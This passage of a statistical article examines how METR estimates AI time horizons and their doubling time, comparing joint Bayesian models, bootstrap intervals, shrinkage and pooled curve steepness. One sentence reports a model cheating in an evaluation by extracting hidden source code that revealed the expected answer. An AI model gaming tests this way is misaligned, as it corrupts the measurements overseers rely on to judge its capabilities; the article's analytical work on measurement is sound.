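| METR's procedure | One for each AI model | Fixed at log human time | Fitted afterwards |
| Shared-slope fit | One for all AI models and tasks | Fixed at log human time | Fitted afterwards |
| Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 | One for all AI models and tasks | Estimated from all AI models' results, with human time and task family | Not part of the fit |
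| BRIDGE, by Liu and colleagues | One for each task | Estimated from all AI models' results, then linked to human time | Fitted afterwards |
| Moss's model | One for each task | Estimated from all AI models' results, with human time | Estimated in the same fit |

A joint model estimates each task's difficulty using the results of all the AI models, so if o3 and Claude Opus 4 both fail a task that looked easy based on how long it takes humans, passing it raises GPT-5's estimated ability more. The joint model also estimates the trend over time in the same fit, so GPT-5's release date can also affect its estimated ability.

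Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 shares task difficulties across AI models but uses release dates only to plot the results. As with METR's horizons, the exponential growth in the plot therefore cannot come from an assumed trend, but estimating a doubling time still requires a second stage.

Model 2 is more detailed than Moss's model in other respects. It has an effect for each task family as well as each task, so it does not need METR's square-root weights. It also lets the spread of difficulties change with human time. Finally, it allows repeated runs of the same task by the same AI model to be correlated, whereas Moss's equations have no term for this. Task effects do not fully explain why these runs so often agree. For example, GPT-5 might pass a task every time because it can use a particular software library, while an AI model of similar ability fails every time.

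Before fitting, BRIDGE counts an AI model as passing a METR task if at least half of its runs succeeded, which discards the difference between four successes out of eight and eight out of eight. It combines METR's TH1 results with those from four other benchmarks and estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations, although only 51% of the possible pairs of AI model and task have a result. It then fits a line relating difficulty to log human time on METR's tasks, and estimates the trend from the best AI model released in each two-month period.

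The estimated doubling time depends on which variable that line predicts. Liu and colleagues predict log human time from difficulty, whereas Moss's model predicts difficulty from log human time. In the BRIDGE fit, human time is 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty, and the line explains 81% of the variation. Fitting the same points in the other direction and then inverting the line would give a factor of about 2.7. The doubling time would then be 19% shorter, even with identical test results, abilities and difficulties.

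None of the designs in the table fixes difficulty at log human time while putting the trend inside the fit. Such a statistical model would be easy to write by adding a trend and scatter to the log horizons in the shared-slope fit:

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta\,(a + g\,d_j + e_j - \log t_i), \qquad e_j \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $\beta$ is the common steepness, and $a$, $g$ and $e_j$ have the same meaning as in METR's second stage. Comparing this fit with the ordinary shared-slope fit would isolate the effect of estimating the trend in one step. Moss's model differs from METR's procedure in its steepness, its task effects and its treatment of the trend, so if their doubling times differ, the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible.

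### Barry's Bayesian model for METR

Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, described another Bayesian model in comments on Moss's post. He had designed it to fit into METR's code and was trying to make a standalone version. It seems to have remained unpublished. Nguyen and Fithian thank Barry for discussions in their later paper, but the only work of his they cite is METR's March 2026 note, which does not include the model.

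In his comments, Barry does not give the equations or explain whether the fit includes the trend. Unlike Moss, he treats tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with only a researcher's estimate, and calculates horizons using the measured ones. He recalled hearing that, where METR had both figures, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss uses a single $\sigma$ for both groups, so the poor estimates make all tasks look less predictable.

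The treatment of these tasks might explain part of a large disagreement between Barry's and Moss's estimates. On the older TH1 data, Barry's 80% horizons for the strongest recent AI models were about twice METR's, while those from Moss's preferred version were much shorter than METR's. Barry's 50% horizons were often somewhat longer than METR's but mostly within the margins of uncertainty. After a quick look at Moss's code, Barry guessed that the separate treatment of estimated times contributed to the disagreement. Testing this would require fitting both statistical models to the same tasks.

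## How does measurement error reach the doubling time?

Errors in the horizons change the doubling time only when they change the slope of the trend line. An error that all AI models share equally does not change the slope, but if only GPT-4's horizon is too high, the line becomes flatter and the doubling time gets longer. The uncertainty in the doubling time depends on how large the errors are and how much the models share them.

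### Where the errors come from

Chance affects every run, so GPT-5 might pass a task on five of its eight runs, and on six if METR repeated them. The choice of tasks also adds error, because METR's 228 tasks are a sample of all the tasks it could have written, and another sample would have a different mix of easy and hard ones. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons.

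The scatter around the trend would remain even if METR measured every horizon perfectly. Because of this scatter, the slope depends on which AI models developers happened to release and METR chose to include. Any two AI models would give the same line if there were no scatter or measurement error.

The three usual ways of calculating an interval cover different sources:

| Source of error | Least-squares standard error | METR's hierarchical bootstrap | Joint model |
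|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of tasks | Only the part that differs between AI models | Yes | Yes, through the task effects |
| Choice of AI models | Yes, through the scatter | No | Yes, through the scatter |
| Scatter around the trend | Yes | No | Yes |

All three treat the human times as exact unless the analyst adds something to represent their errors.

### What a least-squares standard error covers

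The textbook standard error of a slope uses only the distances of the points from the fitted line:

$$\text{SE}(\hat g) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S} \cdot \frac{\sum_j \hat e_j^{\,2}}{n-2}}, \qquad S = \sum_j (d_j - \bar d)^2$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimated slope, $\hat e_j$ is the distance of AI model $j$ from the line, $n$ is the number of AI models and $\bar d$ is their average release date.

For the six AI models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the squared distances add up to 0.46. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a residual spread of 0.34 doublings. $S$ is 616,790 when dates are in days, so the standard error of the slope is 0.34 ÷ √616,790, or 0.00043 doublings per day. That is 0.16 doublings a year, compared with a slope of 2.4. With only six points, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. The doubling time is 152 days, with a 95%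 interval of about 129 to 187 days.

This calculation needs no information about tasks or runs. Any error that scatters the horizons around the line widens the interval. An error that raises all the horizons equally changes neither their distances from the line nor the doubling time. An error that grows steadily with release date also leaves those distances unchanged, but it does change the doubling time, and it can't be detected from the residuals.

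### The hierarchical bootstrap

METR estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on artificial datasets drawn from the real one. The bootstrap is hierarchical because it draws task families first, then tasks, then runs.

For each artificial dataset, the program draws 79 families with replacement from the 79 in TH1.1, so some appear more than once and, on average, about 29 do not appear. It then draws tasks with replacement within each drawn family, and runs within each drawn task. It recalculates the family weights, fits the curves again, and fits a line through the new horizons to get a new doubling time. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these doubling times. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and obtained an interval of 166 to 240 days around their estimate of 207 days.

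The bootstrap draws whole families, so similar tasks tend to appear or disappear together. Nine crossword tasks, for example, do not count as nine separate pieces of evidence. Drawing only runs would keep the same tasks every time and give much narrower intervals, which would show how much the results might change if METR repeated the same test.

METR's intervals instead show how far an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, so they are too wide for comparing results on the same tasks. When METR changed its testing software, o3's horizon on the TH1 tasks was 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) with the old software and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with the new. These intervals overlap almost completely, but o3 scored significantly higher with the old software in a task-by-task comparison. Most of the uncertainty in each horizon comes from the choice of tasks, and that part cancels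 when both horizons are measured on the same tasks.

This bootstrap does not resample the AI models. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues explain that the shaded region around their headline trend combines the uncertainty from tasks and runs. They resampled AI models separately, in a sensitivity analysis of when horizons will reach a month of work. In that analysis, they also varied the weighting and regularization, added noise to the human times, and combined everything into an overall range. Tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty.

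The headline interval therefore describes how well METR knows the trend among the AI models in its table, but leaves out the possibility that a different set of releases would have given a different slope. This matters most when there are few AI models or when one is far from the rest. Resampling the six AI models in the example would leave GPT-4 out of about a third of the samples. The lines for those samples would be fitted to nine months of releases, and using the other five models once each gives a doubling time of 118 days instead of 152. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier AI models came out in that period.

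### Why shared errors can cancel

The errors in METR's horizons are strongly correlated between AI models, according to Kwa and colleagues. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for their length, every AI model's horizon will be too high. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the slope of the trend is more certain than the horizon of any particular AI model.

To see how much difference this makes, write the estimated log horizon as

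$$y_j = a + g\,d_j + v_j + m_j$$

where $v_j$ is the AI model's true distance from the trend and $m_j$ is the measurement error. With base-2 logarithms, both are in doublings. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the log horizons:

$$\hat g = \sum_j \ell_j\, y_j, \qquad \ell_j = \frac{d_j - \bar d}{S}$$

AI models released before the average date have negative weights and later ones have positive weights. The weights add up to zero, so the constant $a$ disappears. Multiplying each weight by its release date and adding the products gives exactly 1, so the true slope $g$ remains:

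$$\hat g = g + \sum_j \ell_j\,(v_j + m_j)$$

Let $C_{jk}$ be the covariance between the measurement errors of AI models $j$ and $k$, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard errors. When $j$ and $k$ are the same AI model, it is simply the squared standard error. If the scatter is independent from one AI model to the next and unrelated to the measurement errors, the variance of the slope is

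$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \sum_j \sum_k \ell_j\, \ell_k\, C_{jk}$$

METR's bootstrap estimates the second term, but its interval leaves out the first, which comes from the scatter. Generalised least squares could also use the covariance matrix to get better weights for fitting the line.

The formula becomes much simpler if every horizon has the same standard error $s$ and every pair of errors has the same correlation $r$. The shared part of the errors is then multiplied by the sum of the weights, which is zero, and

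$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{\tau^2 + (1-r)\,s^2}{S}$$

If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, only 30% of the variance from measurement error affects the slope, and the slope's standard error due to measurement error falls to 55% of its value for independent errors. The uncertainty in each horizon is still $s$.

### The six AI models again

METR's 95% intervals give the size of the measurement errors, since each interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. GPT-4's interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes is 2.11 doublings wide, so its standard error is 0.54 doublings. The last column of the table contains each standard error multiplied by the AI model's weight in the slope, with dates measured in years.

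| AI model | METR's 95% interval (minutes) | Standard error (doublings) | Change in slope if the horizon is one standard error too high (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 0.54 | −0.220 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 to 106 | 0.44 | +0.006 |
| o3 | 74 to 201 | 0.37 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 to 170 | 0.40 | +0.026 |
| GPT-5 | 117 to 480 | 0.52 | +0.058 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 to 729 | 0.54 | +0.094 |

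If the errors are independent, the standard error of the growth rate is the square root of the sum of their squared effects, or 0.25 doublings a year. This gives a 95% interval of about 127 to 191 days for the doubling time. GPT-4 accounts for almost four-fifths of the variance, although its horizon is at least as certain as that of Claude Opus 4.5.

If all six horizons are one standard error too high, the effects of these errors on the slope add up to nearly zero. The slope falls by 0.02 doublings a year, which lengthens the doubling time by a little over a day.

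If the correlation between every pair of errors is 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 doublings a year and the interval for the doubling time is about 137 to 172 days. The 0.7 is only an illustration. The nearest published figure is 0.40, the average correlation between AI models' unexpected successes and failures on individual tasks, which is not quite the same quantity. With 0.40, the interval is 132 to 181 days.

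The spread of the residuals is a weak check on whether the errors are independent. If they were, and the true horizons lay exactly on a line, the residuals would have a spread of about 0.45 doublings, and any real scatter in the horizons would increase it. The observed spread is 0.34. This suggests the AI models share part of their error, but independent errors would produce a spread this small or smaller about 30% of the time.

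With a correlation of 0.7, measurement error alone would produce a spread of about 0.26 doublings. The rest would be true scatter, with $\tau$ of about 0.22 doublings. Including that scatter widens the interval from 137–172 days to about 134–177 days.

### When shared errors tilt the line

The cancellation works only if GPT-4 shares its error with the AI models of 2025. Their errors may have little in common, because GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's is over three hours. A suite with unusually easy four-hour tasks would raise the measured horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 but barely change GPT-4's, since GPT-4 would fail most of those tasks anyway.

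Suppose the errors in the horizons of the five 2025 AI models have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with GPT-4's error. The 95% interval for the doubling time is then about 124 to 198 days, slightly wider than with independent errors. The shared error moves the five newer horizons up or down together but not GPT-4's, which changes the slope of the fitted line. The slope's uncertainty depends most on the correlation between the errors of the oldest and newest models, so a high average correlation is not enough to reduce it.

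METR's change of suite shows that such a tilt can happen. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of all five 2025 AI models in the example rose by between 7% and 55%. The doubling time for the same six AI models is 182 days with their TH1 horizons and 152 days with their TH1.1 horizons. The TH1 figure is outside the interval of 137 to 172 days, which assumes a correlation of 0.7 throughout.

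The new suite was not a random draw of tasks, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Because the two suites share many tasks, METR also cautions against reading much into the fact that the new doubling time lies inside the old interval. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, so estimates from overlapping suites should agree more closely than the interval's width suggests.

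The spread of the residuals cannot show whether GPT-4's horizon shares the errors in the other models' horizons. The fitted line passes close to GPT-4 almost regardless of its horizon, so an error in that horizon changes the slope much more than it changes the residuals.

### Does the bootstrap use the same tasks for every AI model?

To capture the correlations between the errors in the AI models' horizons, a bootstrap has to give every model the same resampled tasks. If a sample contains many easy long tasks, the horizons of all strong models rise together, as they would with a real suite of that kind. With separate draws, GPT-5 might get easy tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 hard ones in the same round, and the slopes would vary as if the errors were independent.

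METR's descriptions of its procedure seem to conflict. Kwa and colleagues' argument about correlated errors makes sense for their interval only if all the AI models share each draw of tasks. But Barry's note for METR describes a bootstrap "done independently for each LLM". The note is mainly about individual horizons, and one AI model's interval is the same whether or not the others receive the same tasks. Barry might also mean that the program fits each AI model's curve separately after a shared draw.

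*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a command for METR's public analysis code that supplies one file of runs and one file of bootstrap results for the whole headline figure. We would expect a single bootstrap file if the AI models shared draws, but the file could also contain results drawn separately for each model, so the command doesn't show whether the draws were shared.

The width of METR's published interval also hints that the draws were shared. For AI models released since 2023, METR reports a doubling time of 131 days with an interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies a standard error of about 0.29 doublings a year in the slope. Independent errors gave 0.25 for the six AI models, and METR's fit should have a smaller standard error because it covers the same period with more AI models. Separate draws would probably give a narrower interval than METR's. Shared draws could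 give one as wide as METR's if old and new AI models respond to different tasks. The standard error was 0.28 in the example with no correlation between GPT-4 and the others.

Shared draws are therefore the more likely explanation, although METR's fit includes AI models whose measurement errors could differ from those in the example. If shared draws are the explanation, the bootstrap includes the correlations, but they do not make the slope since 2023 more certain than independent errors would.

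Kwa and colleagues' broader conclusion holds in any case. Individual horizons are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, but the doubling time since 2023 is uncertain by only about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 6.5 doublings above GPT-4's, so an error of one doubling in either horizon is fairly small compared with the growth between them.

### How a joint model shares the errors

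A joint model gets the correlations from its task effects. Suppose o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 all fail an unusually large number of two-hour tasks. METR's procedure lowers all three horizon estimates. A joint model can also attribute the failures to tasks that are hard for their length. The results of other AI models and the usual spread of task effects, $\sigma$, determine how much it attributes to each cause.

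The joint model cannot determine task difficulty and AI ability exactly. Some plausible sets of parameter values have harder tasks and more capable AI models, while others have easier tasks and less capable ones. The estimated abilities of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 therefore rise and fall together across sets. Each set also has its own trend line, so raising all abilities equally does not change the slope. The analyst does not need to choose a correlation or calculate a covariance matrix to account for this shared variation.

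Shared errors can still tilt the line through the difficulty slope, $\gamma$, because a percentage error in $\gamma$ causes the same percentage error in the doubling time. A rough calculation shows how large this error is likely to be. If 228 tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, their log human times would have a standard deviation of about 3.3. With $\sigma$ at 1.51, the estimate from the Bayesian joint model fitted to TH1.1, the standard error of $\gamma$ would be about

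$$\frac{1.51}{3.3\sqrt{228}} = 0.03$$

Since $\gamma$ is close to 1, this is an uncertainty of about 3% in the doubling time, or four days in 131.

That calculation assumes that the 228 task effects are unrelated. If tasks in the same family were equally easy or hard for their length, the suite would contain only 79 separate pieces of evidence, and the uncertainty would rise to about 5%. The Bayesian joint model has no family effects, so its interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

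### Repeated runs and overconfidence

A joint model can also be overconfident if it treats repeated runs as independent. If an AI model has a 50% chance of passing a task and its runs are independent, eight runs will all have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. With a 90% chance of passing, they will all agree about 43% of the time. Using the success probabilities from the shared-slope fit, Nguyen and Fithian calculated that independent runs would all agree for about 60% of pairs of AI model and task. The actual figure was 83%.

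Task effects account for part of the gap, because an AI model may pass an unusually easy task every time and fail an unusually hard one every time. A joint model that includes task effects would therefore predict more than 60%. However, task effects cannot explain agreement that is specific to one AI model on one task.

Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 deals with the remaining agreement through a correlation $\rho$ between one AI model's runs on the same task. The value of $n$ runs, counted in independent runs, is then

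$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

When METR tried a curve with this feature, Barry fixed the correlation at 0.1, which makes eight runs equivalent to 4.7 independent ones. GPT-5's runs suggest a much higher value, since all of them had the same outcome on about two-thirds of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If each of these tasks had a 50% chance of success on average, the correlation would have to be about 0.75 for eight runs to match that often, and the eight would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent runs. The 0.75 correlation combines ordinary task effects with GPT-5's particular strengths and weaknesses, so the $\rho$ in a joint model should be lower.

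Because runs of the same task agree so closely, extra runs add little precision. At a correlation of 0.75, increasing the runs per task from 8 to 16 would reduce the variance of GPT-5's average success rate by only 2%. Doubling the number of unrelated tasks would halve the variance.

A joint model that ignores $\rho$ counts GPT-5's 1,800 or so runs as far more evidence than they are, and gives its ability too narrow an interval. This affects the interval for the doubling time much less, provided that the model includes scatter around the trend. If GPT-5's ability looks too high because a few tasks happen to suit it, the model will treat most of the excess as a real distance from the trend and estimate a larger $\tau$. The simplified formula for the slope's variance adds $\tau^2$ to the independent part of the measurement error, so overestimating $\tau^2$ and underestimating the error by the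 same amount leaves the slope's interval unchanged. Without a scatter term, the model couldn't compensate in this way, and the slope's interval would be too narrow.

METR's curves also treat runs as independent, but its bootstrap mostly prevents this from narrowing the intervals. A task that GPT-5 passed eight times out of eight has eight passes whenever the bootstrap draws it, so the results vary mainly with which tasks are drawn.

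The Bayesian joint model's interval for the doubling time is 3.7 to 5.1 months, which is about a fifth narrower than METR's interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months (107 to 161 days), even though METR's leaves out the scatter. The joint model may gain precision by estimating how hard each task is, but some of the difference probably arises because it ignores task families. Adding family effects and a correlation between runs to the joint model would show how much of the extra precision is real.

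## What happens to AI models that are poorly measured?

Ordinary least squares gives a poorly measured horizon the same weight as a well-measured one. If METR had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of its horizon would have roughly doubled, but a 60-minute estimate would have counted just as much in the second stage. A joint model gives an uncertain estimate less weight, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have less influence on the trend line, and its own estimated horizon would move towards the line, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

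### How far a horizon moves

Let $y_j$ be an AI model's estimated log horizon, $s_j$ its standard error, and $m_j$ the height of the trend line on its release date, all in doublings. The true log horizon, $\theta_j$, is probably close to both $y_j$ and $m_j$. If measurement errors and scatter both follow normal distributions, the most probable value of $\theta_j$ is the one that minimises

$$\frac{(y_j - \theta_j)^2}{s_j^2} + \frac{(\theta_j - m_j)^2}{\tau^2}$$

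Moving $\theta_j$ away from the test results increases the left-hand term, and moving it away from the trend increases the right-hand one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\, y_j + (1 - w_j)\, m_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the AI model's own results, and the rest comes from the trend. A very precise measurement has a weight near 1. When the standard error equals the scatter, the estimate moves halfway to the trend.

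Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 doublings and the measurement errors are independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a standard error of 0.44 doublings, so its own measurement gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.19), or 0.56. Its estimated horizon moves from 60 minutes to about 69, which is 44% of the way to the line's 83 minutes on a log scale. With twice the standard error, the weight would be 0.24 and the estimate would move to about 77 minutes.

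| AI model | Own estimate (minutes) | Line (minutes) | Weight on own estimate | Shrunken estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 83 | 0.56 | 69 |
| o3 | 121 | 105 | 0.65 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 123 | 0.61 | 109 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 175 | 0.48 | 193 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 287 | 0.46 | 302 |

Shrinkage also narrows the intervals, because the trend adds information. If the trend line were known exactly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's standard error would fall from 0.44 to 0.33 doublings, and its interval would narrow from 32–106 minutes to about 44–108 minutes. The shrunken estimates already incorporate the trend, so they are unsuitable as data for a second regression.

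A joint model fitted to the runs doesn't calculate $s_j$, but it makes the same trade-off. An AI model with few informative results has a wide range of plausible abilities, so the trend has more effect on its estimate.

A shrunken estimate is only as reliable as the estimate of measurement error used to compute it. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%, which would move Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shrunken estimate from 69 minutes to only about 71. Other errors are much harder to express as a standard error. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the AI model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A bootstrap over tasks and runs keeps the scoring rule fixed, so a weight based on its interval would be too high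 for such a horizon.

### When the scatter estimate falls to zero

In practice, the analyst has to estimate $\tau$, and a wrong assumption about the errors can make the estimate badly wrong. A simple method takes the observed variance around the line and subtracts the variance expected from measurement error. In the six-model example, the observed spread of 0.34 doublings is smaller than the 0.45 expected from independent errors, so the difference is negative and the estimate of $\tau$ is zero.

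Every weight $w_j$ is then also zero. The estimated horizons are 83 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 175 minutes for GPT-5, exactly the values on the line, as if release date determined ability.

The mistake is to treat correlated errors as independent. With the illustrative correlation of 0.7, $\tau$ is 0.22 instead, and only the unshared 30% of the error variance should go into the formula. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives a weight of 0.45 and a horizon of about 72 minutes, close to the 69 in the table even though $\tau$ is less than half as large.

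A Bayesian prior can keep $\tau$ away from zero, but with only six AI models the choice of prior would have a large effect. Including task effects, which account for much of the correlation between the errors, is better. Using more AI models would also help, because the spread around a line through six points is very uncertain.

### At the top of the task suite

Horizons are hardest to measure when an AI model can solve most of the longest tasks. Suppose an AI model has a horizon of 16 hours and a steepness of 1. It has a 50% chance of passing a 16-hour task, and doubling its horizon to 32 hours would raise the chance to 67%. If all 31 long tasks in TH1.1 took 16 hours, a model with the 32-hour horizon would pass about five more of them. But luck would typically change the number passed by about three if the task results were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because some of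 the tasks are related.

TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so it cannot show where the success rate of a very strong AI model drops. If an AI model passed every run in the suite, its horizon would have no upper limit, because a higher horizon would always fit the results slightly better. A joint model would still produce a finite estimate, but the upper limit would come entirely from the trend and the assumed scatter.

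Claude Mythos Preview is close to this situation. METR put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On a log scale, the interval extends almost twice as far above 16 hours as below it, because the results rule out low horizons better than high ones. The interval is 2.7 doublings wide, equivalent to a standard error of about 0.69 doublings.

With $\tau$ at 0.5 doublings, the weight on Mythos Preview's own results is 0.35, so the trend supplies about two-thirds of the estimate. The line through the six earlier AI models reaches about 8 hours in March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview. If 16 hours is taken as the measured value, shrinkage reduces it to about 10 hours. In a joint model, Mythos Preview's results would also raise the line, bringing the estimate to about 11 hours. With $\tau$ at 0.22, the joint estimate would be about 9.5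 hours.

These figures are rough, because the formula assumes a symmetric error and "at least 16 hours" is not an ordinary point estimate, but they show how much the estimated horizon depends on the trend. The doubling time is much less sensitive to the choice of procedure. Adding Mythos Preview to the six AI models gives a doubling time of about 142 days with ordinary least squares, and 144 days when each horizon is weighted by $1/(\tau^2 + s_j^2)$. Mythos Preview's own horizon changes by several hours depending on the procedure.

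The human times are also noisy estimates, and the highest of such estimates tend to be too high. METR therefore thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, which would make the strongest AI models' horizons too long. Capping every human time at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

METR also tried SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to estimate what they would be without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggested that the 50% horizon from METR's ordinary logistic curve should be cut by 25 to 40%. METR treats the result with caution because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

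Pulling AI models' estimated horizons towards the trend cannot correct the error from overstated task lengths, because those lengths raise the horizons of all the strongest AI models together and can raise the trend line too. A joint model with an additional equation for the human times could also adjust each task's time, for example by pulling a researcher's guess of 25 hours towards more typical lengths.

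### Pooling the steepness of the curves

A horizon can also be inaccurate because the steepness of its curve is poorly estimated. Flatter curves spread the horizons of stronger and weaker AI models further apart. If an AI model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 4 hours with a steepness of 1, but about 5 hours 40 minutes with a steepness of 0.8. For a weaker AI model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 15 minutes to about 11.

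Until 3 March 2026, METR's program flattened the curves by mistake. Instead of simply maximising the log-likelihood, it maximised

$$C \cdot \text{log-likelihood} - \beta_j^2$$

with $C$ set to 10. The penalty pulled each steepness towards zero, the value at which a task's length makes no difference to the chance of success. This raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR fixed the problem by increasing $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

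The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, but it has a smaller effect on the trend. In the six-model example, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and leaving the others unchanged would lengthen the doubling time from 152 days to about 156.

Zero was a poor target, but pulling each steepness towards the average of all AI models is much more reasonable. A hierarchical version would be

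$$\beta_j \sim N(\bar\beta, \omega^2)$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average steepness and $\omega$ is the standard deviation between AI models. When $\omega$ is very large, each AI model keeps its own steepness. When it is zero, they all have the same one, as in the shared-slope fit.

In work for METR, Alexander Barry found that predictions of unseen results kept improving as he pulled the AI models' slopes more strongly towards their average. The shared-slope fit, the limiting case in which every model has the same slope, predicted held-out task families best. Barry's explanation is that the noise from estimating a separate slope for every model outweighs the benefit.

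Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with a different test, in which they divided the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The shared-slope fit did better than METR's separate curves on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian's own statistical models share the slope but ignore release dates, so an analyst can pool the slopes of different AI models without pooling their horizons.

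Sharing the slope has a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Its own curve has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a steepness of about 0.6. Barry's results imply a shared steepness of about 0.84. Using the shared value lowers the 50% horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon to about 1 hour 35 minutes. The shared-slope horizon is also less sensitive to errors in the human times, as the SIMEX correction lowers it by only 6%.

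Assuming that all AI models have the same steepness can give good predictions on average even if their steepness differs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that steepness was consistent across ability levels on METR's tasks but fell for the strongest AI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If steepness also fell for the strongest models on METR's tasks, assuming a shared steepness would make those models look more reliable on short tasks than they are.

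That study also had to pool steepness, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each AI model, and one number cannot determine both a horizon and a steepness. METR assumed a steepness of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. The 0.6 is per doubling of human time, so it corresponds to about 0.87 in the natural-log formula for METR's curves.

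On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the original method and always within a factor of two. It worked less well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much higher true steepness. METR's method turned high overall scores there into horizons that were much too long, so the estimated growth was too fast. If all the tasks took about the same time, for example, assuming half the true steepness would double each AI model's distance from that time on a log scale, and so double the growth rate of the trend. Pooling towards the wrong steepness can therefore bias the doubling time as well as the horizons.

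### Choosing the record-setters

Researchers usually want the trend at the frontier, so they leave out AI models that were weaker than others available at the time. In its cross-domain study, METR kept only AI models whose estimated horizon was higher than that of every earlier model. This rule favours more capable AI models, but it also favours those whose measurement error happened to be positive.

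Suppose two AI models with the same true horizon are released at the same time, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.5 doublings. On average, the higher estimate will be 0.28 doublings above the truth, or about 21% too long. With five equally capable AI models, the highest estimate will be about 50% too long. Correlated errors reduce this bias, because an error that raises all the estimates equally does not change which one is highest.

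The bias would affect the doubling time only if it changed over time. It could grow if developers release more competing AI models or if measurement errors get larger. TH1.1's saturation is a reason to expect larger errors for recent AI models, so their records may owe more to luck and make progress look faster than it is.

A strict record rule can also exclude good AI models. Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3, with an estimated horizon of 101 minutes compared with o3's 121. The rule would drop Claude Opus 4, although the difference is only 0.26 doublings and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.4. Dropping it shortens the doubling time in the six-model example by only a day or two.

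METR's usual rule is looser, as it also includes AI models near the frontier. But when METR moved to TH1.1, it left some AI models out because they had been far from the frontier. Of the 14 it re-estimated, it counts 11 as state of the art. The public data therefore contain relatively few weaker AI models.

Estimating a trend jointly does not solve this problem by itself. The line $\alpha + \delta d$ describes the typical AI model in the data, and if the analyst has already removed the weaker ones, the scatter around the line will not follow the normal distribution that the joint model assumes. A frontier needs a separate definition, such as the highest true ability among all AI models released so far:

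$$F(d) = \max_{k:\, d_k \le d} \theta_k$$

The analyst would calculate $F(d)$ for every plausible set of abilities that the joint model produces. Claude Opus 4 would hold the record in some sets and o3 in others, so the estimate would include uncertainty about which was better. Shrinkage would offset some of the luck in the highest estimates.

For this to work, the data must include AI models below the frontier, or at least the statistical model must include the rule that removed them. The data must also cover the important releases. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable AI models, and in May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A joint model could use the trend to guess their abilities, but the guess would not be based on any evidence about those two AI models.

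### Can shrinkage hide a real jump?

If an AI model is far more capable than the trend predicts, a joint model may wrongly treat part of the difference as measurement error. This effect could be large for Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, compared with 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released only two and a half months earlier, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard error of 0.93 doublings. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and the trend line is fitted to the six earlier AI models, shrinkage would reduce the 12-hour estimate to about 7.6 hours and the apparent jump between the two Claude models from 1.2 doublings to 0.6.

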